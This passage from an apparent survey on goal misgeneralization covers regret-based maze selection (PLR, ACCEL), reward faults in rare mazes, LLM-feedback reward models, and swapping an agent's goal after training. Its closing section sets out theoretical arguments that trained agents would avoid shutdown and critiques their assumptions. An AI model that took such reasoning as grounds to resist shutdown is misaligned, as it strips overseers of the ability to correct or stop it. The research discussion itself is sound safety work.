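Two methods, PLR and ACCEL, used regret to select training mazes. PLR stores mazes in which the agent's regret has been high and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL also makes small changes to the stored mazes to create similar ones. In the corner task, every version of both methods learned the right goal when 1% of the mazes were revealing, and some did so with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret values did best, performing well in all three tasks at every nonzero share of revealing mazes, even one in 100,000.

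Exact values require the best possible return in each maze, which the researchers calculated with a program written for these environments. For a more complicated task, a designer would have to estimate the values. The usual estimate subtracts the agent's current average return from the highest return it has ever achieved in that maze. For example, if a corner-seeking mouse once happened to reach the cheese and earned 0.8, but now averages 0.1, the estimate is 0.7 and the maze goes into the store. If the mouse never found the cheese, both returns are 0 and so is the estimate, which is the same result as if it had mastered the maze, even though its behaviour there is the worst possible.

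This weakness mattered most in the keys and chests environment. The revealing mazes there contained few chests, so an agent was unlikely to earn a high return in them by chance. ACCEL with estimated regret did worse there than ordinary training. The methods also depend on which mazes the adversary can create. When training included no revealing mazes, PLR could not find any. ACCEL could still succeed if its changes to mazes included moving the cheese away from the corner, but someone has to allow that kind of change.

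### The reward in the rare cases

These results all assume that the reward is reliable in the revealing mazes, which are the ones a designer is least likely to have considered. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption and acknowledge that in practice reward functions may be wrong in such cases.

A designer might write a success test that checks whether the mouse is in the top left corner, because the cheese was there in every example. A mouse that seeks the corner then has a regret of 0 in every maze, so the adversary cannot expose the error. An error confined to a few mazes could do even more harm. If the test rewards touching the dish instead of the cheese in one maze out of 1,000, the error would hardly affect ordinary training. But a mouse that goes to the cheese would have high regret in those mazes. The adversary searches for high regret, whether it comes from a failure of the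 agent or a fault in the reward, so it would select those mazes repeatedly and train the mouse to go to the dish.

A goal-conditioned reward can help here. If the program knows where the mouse and the cheese are, one success test that compares their positions is correct in every maze, even unusual ones. An image classifier trained on pictures of cheese in the corner may be wrong when the cheese is elsewhere. Regret-based training therefore reduces the work of finding unusual cases, but someone still has to make sure the success test is correct in them.

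Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tried having a language model do this work. They paused a maze agent's training two thirds of the way through and gave GPT-4 Turbo 300 records of its behaviour. In 80% of queries, the responses identified that training didn't distinguish the cheese from its location. Following GPT-4 Turbo's suggestion, the researchers ran the agent in new mazes where the cheese's location varied, then had GPT-4 Turbo compare 1,800 pairs of attempts. They trained a reward model on those comparisons and used it to finish training the agent in the original mazes.

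This improved test performance for seven sizes of the area where the cheese could appear during training, and matched the original reward for three others. It didn't help when the cheese had only one possible position. The model couldn't solve the mazes itself, so judging attempts was apparently easier than making them. But a person had described the task's purpose to the model, and in a maze the variation missing from training is easy to guess.

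### Replacing the goal after training

If training may produce the wrong goal, one precaution is to make the goal replaceable. A user can change the input g of a goal-conditioned policy without retraining it. Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, want to make goals replaceable in systems without such an input. They would let a system learn about the world by any effective method, and then they would choose its goal from the concepts it had formed.

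People could give a language-model agent its goal in words. In other systems, they might find the internal pattern that represents a concept and connect it to the part that evaluates plans. The argument is that rewards can convey a concept such as kindness only through examples that would also fit many other concepts, whereas a system trained on a lot of text may already represent kindness well. The idea should appeal to anyone who shares Byrnes's worry about small errors in reward functions.

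The proposal assumes that the system has formed the right concept and that people can identify it. A system's concept of human flourishing might match people's in every case they check but differ in others, so the system could still pursue the wrong goal. The concept must also keep its meaning as the system learns more, and developers must be able to pause training while they can still safely intervene. Supporters acknowledge that these problems are unsolved, but consider selecting a concept easier than creating one through rewards. This is plausible for language models but hard to test for abstract goals.

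A further assumption is that the chosen concept will control what the system does. π0.5 located the requested object but usually reached elsewhere, so selecting the right concept would not have been enough. However, Zhang and colleagues' correction shows that engineers can strengthen a representation's influence once they have found it.

Attempts to redirect agents with no goal input have had mixed results. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes earlier work by Mini and colleagues, who found parts of a maze-solving network that responded to cheese and could redirect the agent by altering them. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports a similar attempt in the survival game Craftax, with an agent of about five million parameters. Simple classifiers given the agent's internal activity predicted its current goal no better than classifiers given only its observations,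 and steering the agent with what the classifiers had learned didn't change its goal.

A second method worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent on other rewards, such as one for hunting cows, and copied the changed weights into the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of the five million weights was enough to make the original do the new task as well as the retrained copy. But each transfer worked for only one goal and required training on a reward for that goal, so the method does not reduce the work of designing rewards. The researcher concluded that the agent had a collection of goal-specific reflexes rather than a general planner that could pursue any goal. A model trained on language may be different, since it has learned about far more possible goals.

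### Why an agent might avoid shutdown

Replacing a goal also requires the agent to let people intervene. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that it would. The paper defines the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which a trained agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. For the CoinRun agent, this set includes rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the end of the level.

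Suppose the agent enters a new situation in which it can either shut down or continue. Training doesn't determine the reward for any state it can reach from there, so the proof can exchange the rewards of two such states to get another goal that fits the training equally well. For example, with γ = 0.9, a goal might give 1 for the shutdown state, which the agent enters only once, and 0.05 per step for another state where it can stay forever. Staying there is worth 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5, so shutting down is better. After the exchange, staying is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 0.05, so staying is better.

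For every state the agent could keep returning to, each goal that favours shutdown therefore has a separate counterpart that opposes shutdown. With nine such states, at most one compatible goal in ten favours shutdown. A higher discount factor makes more states count, because the agent can benefit even from states it revisits only occasionally.

Krakovna and Kramar conclude that a trained agent will probably avoid shutdown, but they assume that it learns a goal at all, that this goal is equivalent to a reward function, and that training picks it at random from the goals compatible with the training rewards. They also assume that rewards are never negative and that the agent can't return from the new situation to any state it saw in training. The random choice is the most doubtful assumption. Brown and Young's agents had strong, systematic preferences that depended on salient features and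 the order of training, and a developer might be able to use such tendencies to make an agent accept shutdown. The theorem is therefore better evidence that training leaves an agent's response to shutdown open than that the agent will resist.

The theorem doesn't apply to a policy that follows its goal input, because g also determines the reward in new states. But such a policy may still have a reason to avoid shutdown. If the arm can deliver its block in ten steps, continuing gives a return of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, and shutting down first gives 0. If the goal doesn't include obeying a shutdown command, the optimal policy is to finish the delivery. This argument doesn't require goals to be chosen at random, but it assumes that the agent can anticipate the effect of being switched off, either because shutdowns occurred in training or because it can plan. A policy that can't plan and never encountered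 a shutdown in training would have no basis for avoiding the switch. If someone changed its goal halfway through an episode, it would take the new g as its input at the next step.
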